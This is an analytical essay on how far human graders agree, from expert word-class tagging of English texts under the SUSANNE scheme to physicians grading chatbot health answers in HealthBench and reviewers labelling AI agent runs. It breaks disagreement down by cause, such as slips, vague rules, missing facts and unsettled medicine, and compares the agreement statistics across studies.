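Anna Babarczy and Sampson did the tagging themselves because they wanted to find the upper limit of human performance, and very few people knew the scheme well enough for that. The two analysts worked independently on about 6,000 words from nine pieces of informal British writing, including business letters, private letters and reports on education. For each word, a program displayed the tags listed in an electronic dictionary, and the analyst chose one or typed in another.

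They then compared the same labels at three levels of detail, by ignoring the finer parts of each tag.

| Level | Number of tags | Differences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 333 | 183 | 97.4% |
| Coarse | 160 | 141 | 98.0% |
| Major word class | 18 | 106 | 98.5% |

The percentages slightly overstate agreement because they are based on all 7,155 lines in the files, including some that hold punctuation marks or paragraph breaks, which leave an analyst little or nothing to decide. On words alone, agreement was about 97.0%, 97.7% and 98.2%.

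Reducing the 333 tags to 18 removed only 77 of the 183 differences, so detail alone explains less than half of the disagreement. The test isn't quite fair to simple schemes, though, because both analysts still worked with the full set of tags. People choosing from only 18 might have made fewer mistakes.

The coarse level is closest to the Helsinki tag set, and Voutilainen's two newcomers agreed on 99.08% of words using that set. The tag sets, manuals and texts all differed between the two studies. Babarczy and colleagues don't know why their own figure was lower, but they suspect that SUSANNE's many distinctions among proper names played a part.

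### The 183 differences by cause

| Cause | Differences | Share | Per 1,000 words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 59 | 32.2% | 9.8 | "HNC" as an organisation, when it stands for Higher National Certificate |
| Slip or misjudgement | 53 | 29.0% | 8.8 | "to" in "to Norman" as the marker of an infinitive |
| Participles | 29 | 15.8% | 4.8 | "training" as a noun or as a verb form |
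| Experimental set-up | 21 | 11.5% | 3.5 | A word that one analyst skipped by accident |
| Vague or inconsistent scheme | 15 | 8.2% | 2.5 | "A.G.M." as a code name or as a common noun |
| Extension needed | 6 | 3.3% | 1.0 | "better off" as an idiom, though the list of idioms omits it |

Some of the slips were careless, as with "to Norman", but avoiding others required the analyst to remember an obscure rule. In "worth four or five years of experience", one analyst tagged "worth" as an adjective, as many traditional grammarians might, but SUSANNE classes it as a preposition in this use. In "1992–93", SUSANNE classes the first number as a year and the second as an ordinary numeral, under a clause that the authors themselves call easy to overlook and arguably not very logical. To correct that mistake, the analyst would have had to recheck the manual as well as the text. Adding rules to a manual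 closes gaps but also gives people more rules to forget, so it may replace some disagreements caused by gaps with others caused by forgotten rules.

The participle problem arose because SUSANNE leaves some decisions to a dictionary. The electronic dictionary listed both noun and verb tags for words like "swimming" and "crossing", but had no definitions or examples to show when each tag applied. The authors think a published dictionary with examples would probably have solved this.

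The 21 differences due to the experimental set-up are of little interest. In 15 of them, an analyst working quickly had skipped a word, which an on-screen warning could have prevented. Four more came from misprints, where the analysts had agreed to tag the word the writer meant to type but did not always guess the same word.

The six cases that needed an extension show how hard it is for an expert to follow a rule that gives an obviously wrong answer. The dictionary listed "navy" only as a noun of the same type as "army". In "navy linen trousers", one analyst followed the dictionary, while the other tagged the word as a colour adjective. They had also agreed not to add idioms to the list during the experiment, but one of them sometimes did so anyway.

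Ten of the 15 cases blamed on the scheme itself came from a single contradiction in the manual. One passage implies that acronyms used as countable nouns should be tagged as code names, and another implies that they should be tagged as common nouns. So the analysts disagreed on "A.G.M." (annual general meeting), "AGR" (a type of nuclear reactor) and "NVQs" (vocational qualifications). The other five included a disagreement over whether "sorry" in "sorry I've taken..." is a free-standing word like "please" or a shortened form of "I'm sorry that".

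### The case of "Medau"

Proper names caused 25 of the 59 differences that came from missing information. A name often passes from a person to a place and then to an organisation there, and asking which one a particular sentence refers to can be meaningless. SUSANNE has separate tags for surnames, towns, organisations and so on, so Sampson needed a rule that would always give one answer, and his rule was to tag a name according to its original bearer.

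The texts mentioned the Medau Society, which promotes a form of physical exercise named after the man who pioneered it. The correct tag for "Medau" was therefore surname, but one analyst tagged it as the name of an organisation, which seems a natural choice.

The rule replaced a question that may have no answer with one that has exactly one answer, but the text did not contain that answer. Neither a more clearly worded rule nor a closer reading of the sentence would have helped the analyst. Today an analyst could probably find the name's origin online within a minute, but would first have to suspect that the obvious tag was wrong.

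A criterion such as "does the reply cite a real court case?" has the same weakness unless the graders also have the court records. Missing facts can also produce false agreement. If neither analyst had known where "Medau" came from, both might have chosen "organisation", and the comparison would have counted this as a match.

Abbreviations caused another 11 of the 59 differences, and eight concerned verbs or nouns that were not in the dictionary. SUSANNE tags a verb as transitive only if it takes an object in all its uses, not just in the sentence being tagged. Even an experienced linguist finds that hard to judge from memory.

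### Whether people or definitions were the tighter limit

Babarczy and colleagues conclude that people's ability to apply the scheme limits agreement more than the precision of its definitions does. Their figures support this if one accepts their categories. Resolving all 15 vague cases would have raised agreement on words by only a quarter of a percentage point. Resolving all the disagreements except the slips and the vague cases would have raised it to about 98.9%, still just short of near-ceiling agreement.

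The categories are open to dispute. The authors sorted the differences themselves, so Sampson helped to judge whether his own rules were clear. They also counted the participles separately from the vague cases, although the scheme depends on a dictionary that gave no guidance on them. If the participles and the needed extensions are counted as faults of definition, the number of such faults rises from 15 to 50, almost equal to the 53 slips.

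The result then depends on how to classify the 59 cases of missing information, in which a rule required obscure facts. If such rules count as well defined, people's failures to apply the scheme outnumber its faults by 112 to 50. Counting the rules as badly designed moves all 59 cases to the scheme's faults, which then outnumber people's failures by 109 to 53. The second count is probably more useful to someone writing a rubric, because dropping a rule about the origins of names is easier than finding graders who know them.

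On either count, a rule, a better dictionary or a relevant fact would have settled nearly all the differences. The authors still expect even the most comprehensive scheme to leave some cases undecided, perhaps fewer than 2.5 per 1,000 words.

There is a reason to doubt that a manual can ever be complete, and it comes from Sampson's own work. Sampson (2003), in *Reflections of a dendrographer*, describes a count of the different ways in which English noun phrases are built. A few patterns, such as a determiner followed by a singular noun, recur constantly, but rare patterns are collectively common. The commonest pattern occurred 28 times per 1,000 words. If f is the frequency of some pattern as a fraction of that, then patterns no more frequent than this one account for a share of all noun phrases equal to about

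f^0.4

Setting this share to 1% gives f = 0.00001. One noun phrase in a hundred would then follow a pattern that occurs at most once in about 3.5 million words, and no committee could foresee all of those patterns. The formula fitted a small sample, and Sampson warns that it may not hold for patterns rarer than any he observed. A general rule in the manual may also cover an unfamiliar pattern. The tagging experiment found few vague cases, which suggests that general rules do cover most unfamiliar material, at least for word classes.

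### Tags suggested by a program

Babarczy and colleagues' two analysts each needed more than five hours to tag 3,000 words by hand without help from the dictionary program. When they instead corrected the output of an automatic tagger, which proposed a single tag for each word, they needed 90 and 109 minutes. The danger is that people accept whatever tag the program proposes.

To test this, one analyst corrected the tagger's output while the other chose from the dictionary's list, and then they swapped roles on a second text. They agreed on 96.3% of coarse tags in one text and 95.4% in the other, compared with 98.0% when both had used the list. The authors attributed most of the drop to systematic differences between the two programs. For example, the tagger could label "disturbing" as an adjective, whereas SUSANNE always requires it to be tagged as a participle. Without such cases, agreement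 was 98.1% and 97.3%. The authors concluded that experts can avoid being misled by a program's mistakes when the program has chosen the wrong tag from those the scheme allows for the word.

This reading seems generous. In the excluded cases, which made up nearly half of all the differences, an expert accepted a program's proposed tag even though it broke the scheme's rules. The experiment shows that experts catch a tagger's erratic errors, but it is much weaker evidence that they catch plausible, regular ones.

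Overconfidence may also have caused some disagreements. When one analyst tagged by hand and the other used the dictionary program, agreement on fine tags fell to 95.5% in one text. The authors suspect that the analyst working by hand sometimes relied on memory for whether a verb is transitive instead of looking it up.

### From words to sentence structure

*Definitional and human constraints on structural annotation of English* (Sampson and Babarczy, 2008) extended the comparison from word classes to whole-sentence structure. Experienced analysts again independently annotated the same written texts using the same detailed guidelines. Difficulty in following well-defined rules again limited agreement more than difficulty in defining them, although Sampson and Babarczy found it hard to draw watertight boundaries between categories.

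Annotating a sentence involves several kinds of decision. Sampson, in *Parse Evaluation*, uses the example "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". An analyst first groups the words into phrases, then labels each phrase by its type and, where appropriate, its function in the clause. "The quick brown fox" is a noun phrase that serves as the subject, and "over the lazy dog" is a prepositional phrase that gives the direction of the jump.

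Agreement on such structures is harder to express as a percentage than agreement on tags. Suppose two analyses contain the same relative clause, but one ends it at word 23 and the other at word 22. A widely used measure that counts matching brackets gives no credit for this. Sampson prefers a measure that compares, word by word, the chain of phrases and clauses to which each word belongs, which gives partial credit. The same pair of analyses can score quite badly on the first measure and almost perfectly on the second, so neither score is comparable to the 97.4% for word tags.

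Sampson and Babarczy found that much of the ambiguity in sentence structure makes no practical difference. For instance, in "a cottage near a lake in Cumbria", "in Cumbria" can modify either "lake" or "cottage", but for nearly any purpose both can be taken to be in Cumbria. The Helsinki linguists had the same trouble with prepositions.

Classifying the functions of the parts of a clause was much more troublesome than anything else examined. A likely reason is that these labels depend more on meaning than the others do. In "he died in the war", "in the war" is clearly a prepositional phrase, but it could give the time, place or cause of his death. The writer may not have had a particular one in mind.

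*Grammar without Grammaticality*, Sampson and Babarczy's 2013 book, gives an example of this from the anthropologist Franz Boas. A speaker of Kwakiutl, a language of British Columbia, cannot say that a man is sick without indicating whether the man is visible. A speaker of Ponca has to indicate whether he is moving. English speakers can leave both points open and still express a complete thought. An annotator who had to mark English sentences for visibility would often be guessing at something the writer never decided, and assigning labels for function may sometimes require the same kind of guess.

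In the Finnish experiment, however, labels for function caused no more differences than the other labels, perhaps because its short list of functions left out some of the harder distinctions.

### Debatable, or wrong under the rules

The Sussex results seem to conflict with those of Plank and colleagues, who found most tagging disagreements debatable. In "Noam likes social media", for example, "social" can be an adjective or part of a compound noun. In "Noam goes out tonight", "tonight" can be an adverb or a noun. Plank and colleagues claim only that there are linguistic reasons for both analyses, not that the two are equally good.

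The two studies' findings are compatible because the researchers judged disagreements by different standards and the annotators had different guidance. Plank and colleagues' experts judged whether a tag was linguistically plausible, whereas Babarczy and colleagues asked whether the manual prescribed a different one. A disagreement over the word "worth" could easily count as debatable by the first standard, but it was a mistake by the second. The Sussex analysts also knew their manual intimately, while Plank and colleagues' annotators had no guidance on hard cases.

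Sampson doesn't believe that anything in an English speaker's mind determines whether the street name in a postal address is subordinate to the house number or the other way round. The annotator has to choose one and stick to it, because otherwise nobody could extract reliable statistics from the labels. He describes the decision as "imposed on the data rather than discovered from the data". If two people agree because they applied a rule like this, their agreement isn't evidence about English.

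The Sussex study also weakens an opposing argument from Plank and colleagues, who take regular disagreement as a sign of underlying ambiguity. The Sussex disagreements were regular too, but ten came from one contradiction in the manual and 25 from one rule about names, and neither shows that English is ambiguous. Regular disagreement rules out pure carelessness, but it can come from a gap in the manual or a missing fact.

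To help separate such causes, *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing how much annotators agree with each other with how stable each annotator's own labels are over time. Across four language tasks, annotators contradicted their own earlier labels about 25% of the time.

### Agreement on word senses

Labeling word senses shows more clearly what happens when labels depend on meaning. A dictionary lists several senses for most common words, and an annotator has to choose the one that fits each sentence. Annotators can easily tell a river bank from a bank that lends money, but they have more trouble deciding whether "bank" means the company or the building in "she went to the bank to complain".

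Adam Kilgarriff, a computational linguist, began *95% Replicability for Manual Word Sense Tagging* (1999) with two discouraging results from earlier work. In one study, people agreed on a word's sense 68% of the time on average. In another, researchers retagged part of an existing collection and matched the original labels only 57% of the time. Kilgarriff objected that neither study had tried to maximize agreement.

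In his own study, professional lexicographers tagged each example independently, using detailed dictionary entries, and another lexicographer settled their disagreements. New lexicographers then repeated the whole process for a sample of four words. The two final sets of labels agreed about 95% of the time.

That figure is not comparable with the 97.4% from Sussex or the 99% from Helsinki, which measure agreement between two individuals' first labels. Kilgarriff compared labels after arbitration, which should have removed most careless slips. But his comparison is a stricter test of the whole procedure, because two groups had to arrive at the same answers without discussing the examples with each other. The Helsinki experiments never compared the consensus of one pair of linguists with that of another. Even with good definitions and a second opinion, experts differed on one label in twenty,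 far more than the handful of words per thousand that remained in dispute over word class.

OntoNotes, a later and much larger project, approached the problem by changing the senses. *Consistency in OntoNotes*, a blog post about the finished collection, says that most of the annotation was done twice and the differences were then adjudicated. *OntoNotes: The 90% Solution* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) describes the method for word senses. A linguist grouped an existing dictionary's fine distinctions into broader senses, and annotators tried these out on a sample of 50 sentences. If they agreed on less than 90%, the linguist revised the groups and the annotators tried again. They went on to the rest of the examples only after reaching 90% agreement.

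The 90% was therefore a requirement for a set of senses, and it doesn't measure how well people can distinguish the senses in an ordinary dictionary. Merging senses loses information, as does dropping distinctions from a tag set. But this method has an advantage over writing a 500-page manual first, because the linguist learns after 50 sentences which distinctions people can't draw reliably.

A plain agreement rate also counts all confusions of sense equally. Mistaking a bank's building for the company that owns it lowers the rate as much as mistaking it for a riverside. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha may suit many annotation tasks better, though the weights make the resulting value harder to interpret. To set the weights, someone has to decide how different two meanings are, and annotators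 may disagree about that too.

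## Physicians grading health answers

Most of what people grade in an AI output depends on meaning, as word senses do. HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, includes about 60,000 labels that physicians gave to chatbot replies. This makes medicine a good field for studying how well experts agree on such labels.

### How HealthBench grades a reply

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that a model has to answer. According to Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 for each. Most criteria describe something a good reply should contain, and the rest describe errors. Each carries between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote "States that antibiotics do not treat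 viral infections", which earns 7 points, and "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose", which costs 8. (Warfarin is a blood thinner, and too much of it can cause dangerous bleeding.)

A grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The reply's score is the total points for the criteria it met, divided by the total positive points available. A negative result counts as zero.

A single judgement can change a score a lot. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a conversation with a clinician whose haemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure. A reply earns 10 points for saying in its first one or two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. One reply earned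 only the points for fluids and lost the 10, so its total was −3 and its score was 0. If a grader had judged that its opening said to call for help, the reply would have gained 10 points and avoided the deduction, giving it 17 of 25 points and a score of 0.68.

These criteria are close to structurally checkable. A grader can look for a mention of fluids without judging the reply's overall quality, though it may take a physician to recognise a paraphrase. The physicians' published labels instead cover 34 broader criteria that apply to many conversations. One of these, in Ravichandran and colleagues' paraphrase, requires an emergency referral to appear "early and clearly". In the part of HealthBench that Agnoli and colleagues used, about 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, so the agreement figures leave out most of the rubric.

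### How often the physicians agreed

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed all 60,896 published labels, which came from 186 physicians. The labels cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, and up to five graded the rest. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The paper doesn't report a kappa, but its figures allow an estimate. The physicians marked 77.0% of criteria as met. Two people labelling at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of cases. The observed disagreement was 22.5%, so chance-corrected agreement is about 1 − 22.5/35.4, or 0.36. This is approximate, because a case with five graders has more chances of a split than a case with two.

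Some benchmarks, such as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) for AI agents that review clinical evidence, report Gwet's AC1 as well as kappa. For HealthBench, AC1 would be about 0.65, which is also far below 0.9.

The physicians agreed least about which criteria an answer failed to meet. At these rates, when one physician marks a criterion as not met, a second agrees only about 51% of the time, compared with about 85% when the first marks it as met. The average of the two, 0.68, is called macro-F1. Agnoli and colleagues found almost exactly that value, 0.681, between physicians in a sample of 3,000 cases. GPT-4.1, which does HealthBench's routine grading, reached 0.707 against the physicians in the same sample.

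Borgohain and Mariathas report that the HealthBench paper puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. That range is probably macro-F1, since they give macro-F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes, while the plain agreement rate was between 70% and 81% in every theme.

These rates are very different from those in Helsinki. If slips alone caused the disagreement, each physician would have to slip on about 13% of labels, compared with about 1% of choices for the Helsinki newcomers. If coin tosses on undecidable cases caused all of it, 45% of cases would have to be undecidable.

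A few unusually strict or lenient physicians account for little of the disagreement, since removing the labels of the seven most extreme graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no effect of grading within one's own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

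### Unsettled medicine and missing facts

The study's most useful result concerns 711 prompts that physicians had sorted, in a separate exercise, by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some had none, and others had only what the authors call irreducible uncertainty, meaning that the medicine itself is unsettled. The rest had reducible uncertainty, because they left out a relevant fact or were ambiguously worded. For example, a parent might ask how much of a medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight.

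| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | comparison group |
| Only unsettled medicine | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing facts or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds ratio is the odds of disagreement in one group divided by the odds in the comparison group, so 1 means no difference. Physicians disagreed no more often when the medicine was unsettled than when nothing was uncertain, although the interval is compatible with a modest effect, up to a disagreement rate of about 16%. They disagreed roughly twice as often when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous.

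Prompts with missing facts or ambiguous wording made up 40% of the cases in this comparison but 59% of the disagreements, while prompts where the only uncertainty was unsettled medicine made up 28% of the cases and 19% of the disagreements. This is evidence against the idea that disagreement is concentrated in cases nobody could decide.

The result is not decisive, because physicians can label a reply with confidence even when the medical question is unsettled. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement prevents migraine, and trials conflict. Any physician can tell whether the reply mentions the conflict, even though none can answer the question with confidence. The test therefore shows that physicians can agree on replies about uncertain medicine, but it doesn't count the cases in which "met" and "not met" were equally defensible. Some of those cases may be among the prompts with missing facts,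 since graders can't ask the user for them.

The terms also vary between studies. *ClinAlign* (2026), which sorts medical questions in a similar way, calls uncertainty irreducible if resolving it requires an examination or a test. A question about chest pain that needs an electrocardiogram would fall into that category, even though the medicine is settled and only the test result is missing.

Borgohain and Mariathas consider missing information the best-supported cause of disagreement and suggest writing fuller scenarios. If the association is causal, supplying the missing facts and clarifying the wording would remove about three in ten of the disagreements in this set. But they did not adjust their comparison for the criteria physicians used. If physicians graded replies to incomplete questions on harder criteria, such as whether the reply asked for enough context, the criteria may explain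 part of the difference.

Adding context to the prompts would also leave much of the disagreement in place. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases tagged as lacking enough context for a good answer, and on 25.8% of those tagged as having enough. Even on prompts with no uncertainty, they disagreed in 13.2% of cases, about 13 times the 1% limit for near-ceiling agreement. Unsettled medicine and missing facts can't easily explain those cases, so slips, vague criteria and differences of values are the likelier causes.

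### Evaluative wording

Vague criteria are the cause of disagreement that a rubric's author can do most to address. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to classify the 74 requirements in the shared criteria as factual, procedural or evaluative. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with a larger share of evaluative requirements, but the effect was small. That share, the length of the criterion and the length of the reply together accounted for 1.2% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise the ceiling on agreement.

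Their data can't support such a broad conclusion. The three models' majority vote classed 70% of the requirements as evaluative, which left few checkable ones for comparison. The models also disagreed about which requirements were evaluative. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.43, and their individual estimates of the evaluative share ranged from 71% to 91%. Sorting errors would tend to make a real effect look smaller.

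The share of variance explained is also a poor guide to practical importance when the outcome is yes or no. In the study, the choice of criterion explains only 3.9% of the variance in disagreement. Disagreement occurs 22.5% of the time, so its variance is 0.174, and 3.9% of that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Physicians would then disagree on about 15% of cases for a fairly clear criterion and 31% for a fairly unclear one. Replacing unclear criteria with clear ones could therefore matter substantially, even though nobody could predict from the criterion alone whether two physicians would disagree on a particular reply. Experiments that reword the criteria and remeasure agreement test this more directly.

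In other benchmarks, physicians answer more concrete questions. Each case in Zheng and colleagues' Chinese benchmark has 30 yes/no criteria, many of which name particular drugs, doses or laboratory thresholds. Two separate groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions on the same replies. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct.

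| Benchmark | What physicians judged | Agreement rate | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 34 broad criteria | 77.5% | about 0.36 |
| *ClinConsensus* | 30 criteria for each case | about 77% | about 0.54 |
| German clinical questions | Whether the answer is correct | 80% to 89% | 0.61 |

The figures for *ClinConsensus* are estimates from its average macro-F1 of 0.772 and the share of criteria each group marked as met, 51% and 54%. Its plain agreement rate is almost the same as HealthBench's, but its labels are evenly split, so chance accounts for less of the agreement. This comparison is weak evidence that concrete criteria help, because the questions, languages and physicians also differed. None of the three comes close to 0.9.

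A concrete criterion can still leave room for judgement. Zheng and colleagues found that physicians often disagreed about replies that were broadly plausible but only implied an emergency threshold, a limit on medication or a follow-up plan. One physician may give credit for what a reply implies, while another wants it stated. The manual seems to lack a rule about how explicit a reply has to be, and adding one would probably settle many such cases.

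Some of the general criteria that Zheng and colleagues' physicians consulted when writing their rubrics are much easier to check than others. One is that a reply avoids absolute terms such as "cure" or "miracle drug", which a grader can find by searching the text. Another is that the probability of harm from the suggested measures is low. Agreement among the German physicians also depended heavily on what they were rating. Their alpha was about 0.60 for whether an answer was correct and only 0.21 for how difficult the question was.

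### What the unexplained 81.8% contains

The best-known figure from Borgohain and Mariathas is that 81.8% of the variance lies at the level of the individual case. They conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", meaning inherent in the task. The Helsinki linguists used "structural" in almost the opposite sense, for distinctions that the form of a sentence settles.

The figure comes from a model that divides the variation in the physicians' labels into three parts. Differences in how lenient the physicians are overall account for 2.4%, and differences in how easy the criteria are to meet account for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is the residual, which the model does not explain.

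The model has no term for the case itself. Suppose one reply tells a user with a suspected stroke to call an ambulance at once, and another advises the same user to rest. If every physician marks the referral criterion as met for the first reply and not met for the second, they agree completely, but the difference between the replies still goes into the residual.

The disagreement rate gives an estimate of the size of this effect. For yes/no labels, the variance between graders of the same case equals half the rate at which two graders disagree. Here that is about 0.11, or some 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 60%, so roughly 60 of the 81.8 percentage points are disagreement about particular replies, and the other 22 are differences between cases on which physicians agree.

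Borgohain and Mariathas also compare their 2.4% with a figure of 0.43 from a study in which clinicians rated answers on a scale. But the 0.43 is the reliability of the ratings, so higher is better, while the 2.4% is the share of variance due to some graders being stricter than others, so lower is better. The HealthBench figure that corresponds to 0.43 is about 0.36.

Even the 60% may not be inherent. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from medical specialty, the benchmark's own categories, the length and wording of the texts, and numerical representations of their meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, their best model based on wording and length reached 0.58, and the representations of meaning did no better than chance. But features like these would not have revealed the contradictory rules for acronyms in the Sussex tagging manual, which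 Babarczy and Sampson found by going through their differences one at a time. Borgohain and Mariathas had only the physicians' labels, without reasons or discussion between graders, so they could not sort individual disagreements by cause.

The researchers did find that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. This finding is partly circular, because the researchers measured a reply's quality by the share of physicians who passed it, and a reply that half the physicians pass is by definition one on which they split. When the researchers left a case's own labels out of the measure, it explained 3.0% of the variance, down from 8.3%.

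### A second grade from the same physician

No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody can separate one-off mistakes and passing moods from stable differences between physicians. Most cases had two graders, so when they disagreed, there was no majority view to compare them against.

Having physicians grade the same replies twice would give a direct estimate of how much of their disagreement comes from momentary variation. If they changed 9% of their own labels on a second reading, momentary variation would account for about 9/22.5, or 40%, of the disagreement between physicians. The rest would reflect lasting differences in how they read the criterion or what they consider a good reply. The second reading would have to come long enough after the first for physicians to forget their labels, or the estimate would be too low.

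Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that momentary variation could make up 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this on pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that these pathologists repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive form. For atypia, an abnormality on the border between benign and malignant, the figure was only 53%.

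The self-agreement figure for atypia is too low to apply to HealthBench as a whole. People should agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with each other, and HealthBench's physicians agreed with each other on 77.5% of cases. The range of results for biopsies suggests that consistency depends heavily on the item, so a test in which physicians grade the same replies twice would need both easy and borderline replies.

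In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers compared chatbot advice about nerve-root pain in the lower back with clinical guidelines. Depending on the chatbot, kappa ranged from 0.70 to 1.0 for each reviewer's agreement with their own ratings and from 0.54 to 0.85 for agreement between the two reviewers. Self-agreement was higher for most chatbots but well short of perfect for several. The study used only nine clinical questions, so the margins of error are too wide to show how much of the disagreement between reviewers came from their inconsistency with themselves.

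The blind second look from Helsinki would suit HealthBench well. It would probably remove a smaller share of the differences than it did in 1999, but those that remained would be much more likely to reflect stable disagreement.

### When adjudicators disagree

Many projects skip the second look and ask a more qualified person to settle disputed labels. They usually do this once and treat the answer as final. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had some of their disputed labels settled twice and compared the results.

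The researchers collected 541 chatbot replies to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers read the replies section by section and marked factual errors. Pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of labels, but nearly always because neither had marked an error, and alpha was only 0.15. The researchers then had GPT-5 look for further errors and sent 834 sections, nearly all disputed, for adjudication by general practitioners, who judged mainly from their own knowledge, and fact-checkers, who searched for evidence.

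The general practitioners found errors in 692 of the sections, including at least 282 in which none of the first annotators had marked anything. Much of the early agreement therefore came from annotators missing the same errors.

| | Two general practitioners | Two fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections judged twice | 114 | 203 |
| Both found an error | 90 | 118 |
| Neither found an error | 2 | 19 |
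| They disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 67% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | about 0.15 |

The general practitioners' alpha is so low because they judged that almost every section they saw contained an error. Its 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.27, so the sample is too small to show that they agreed more than they would by chance. When one of them judged a section error-free, the other did too only about 15% of the time.

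Nearly all the sections were already in dispute, so these figures don't describe adjudicators' agreement on ordinary text. The procedure, however, favoured agreement. The adjudicators read the earlier reviewers' comments, and a general practitioner who had found no error, or was unsure, then had to judge the section again, assuming the comments were correct. In about 20% of their judgements, the general practitioners found an error only when they judged the section again. Two adjudicators could therefore agree because both had accepted the same comment without checking it.

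Cecil and Freedman say that their design cannot distinguish simple mistakes from true disagreement, but some of their examples suggest which one occurred. In one example, a reply listed ulcerative colitis, a disease of the large bowel, as a cause of greasy stools. A general practitioner accepted this at first, but admitted the mistake after reading a comment that the disease usually spares the part of the gut that absorbs fat. This was a simple mistake, either a slip or a forgotten fact.

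Another reply claimed that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. The general practitioner judged this correct, while the fact-checker marked it as an error because they found no evidence for it. The two may have been following different rules, since the instructions let fact-checkers treat a lack of evidence as a sign of fabrication, whereas general practitioners answered from what they knew. A good medical source could show whether the claim is true.

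The rules also changed between stages. Cecil and Freedman told the first annotators that they did not need to check references, but told the general practitioners who adjudicated that citing a non-existent publication could count as a minor error. An annotator and an adjudicator could therefore both follow their instructions and still label a section with an invented reference differently.

Graders can also give a section the same label while disagreeing about a claim in it. One section of a reply said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of the usual calories, and described a nutritional drink made for people with diabetes as specific to cystic fibrosis. The fact-checker found a hospital's advice that many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more calories than others, and judged the reply's figure far too high. The general practitioner thought that many children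 do need two to three times the usual amount, but accepted most of the other criticisms. Both marked the section as containing an error, so the comparison counted them as agreeing. A separate criterion for each claim would have shown their disagreement about calories.

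## Recording what an AI agent did and explaining why it failed

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, for example by running commands, clicking on a screen or moving a robot arm. Each run leaves a log of actions and results. Graders can settle some questions by finding the right line in the log, such as whether the agent tested a program after last changing it. But they usually have to infer why the agent failed, because the log doesn't show everything that led to its actions.

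*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison between recording what an agent did and explaining why it failed, because the same reviewers did both for the same runs. The study tested agents on 105 software tasks. In one task, the agent had to fix a game in which collecting a single item moved the counter from 0/2 straight to 2/2. In some runs the agents could see and operate the running program, and in others they had only the code and the command line. The researchers labelled 214 runs in detail, and a second reviewer labelled 32 of these without seeing the first labels.

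| Question about the run | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent learn something relevant by running the software? | 32 of 32 | 1.00 |
| Did it see the relevant behaviour on screen? | 32 of 32 | 1.00 |
| Did it edit before observing the relevant behaviour? | 31 of 32 | 0.94 |
| Did it observe the relevant behaviour before its first edit? | 29 of 32 | 0.82 |
| Did it check the screen after an edit? | 28 of 32 | 0.78 |
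| Did it check the screen after its last edit? | 28 of 32 | 0.77 |
| Did it leave part of the repair unchecked? | 28 of 32 | 0.30 |
| Did it fail to gather relevant evidence? | 16 of 32 | 0.24 |
| Did it make a coding error or leave the repair incomplete? | 15 of 32 | 0.24 |
| Did it misdiagnose the fault? | 2 of 32 | 0.00 |
| Did it misinterpret what it saw? | 1 of 32 | 0.03 |

The first six questions concern what the agent observed, edited and checked. The reviewers agreed on 180 of the 192 labels for these questions, or 94%. On the last five, which concern what went wrong, they agreed on 62 of 160, or 39%.

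The two perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Among the 201 runs in which the agent made substantial edits, a reviewer who knew only whether the agent had access to the screen would have answered the second question correctly in 195, because agents without access couldn't have seen anything on the screen and nearly all agents with access saw the relevant behaviour. The first question required more thought, because about half of the agents without access learned something by running the code.

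The sample is also small. Two reviewers whose true agreement rate was 91% would still agree on all 32 runs about one time in twenty, and it would take about 300 runs without a disagreement to support a rate of 99%. The second reviewer had also seen summaries of earlier results and some worked examples, which may have raised agreement, so the low figures at the bottom of the table are more striking.

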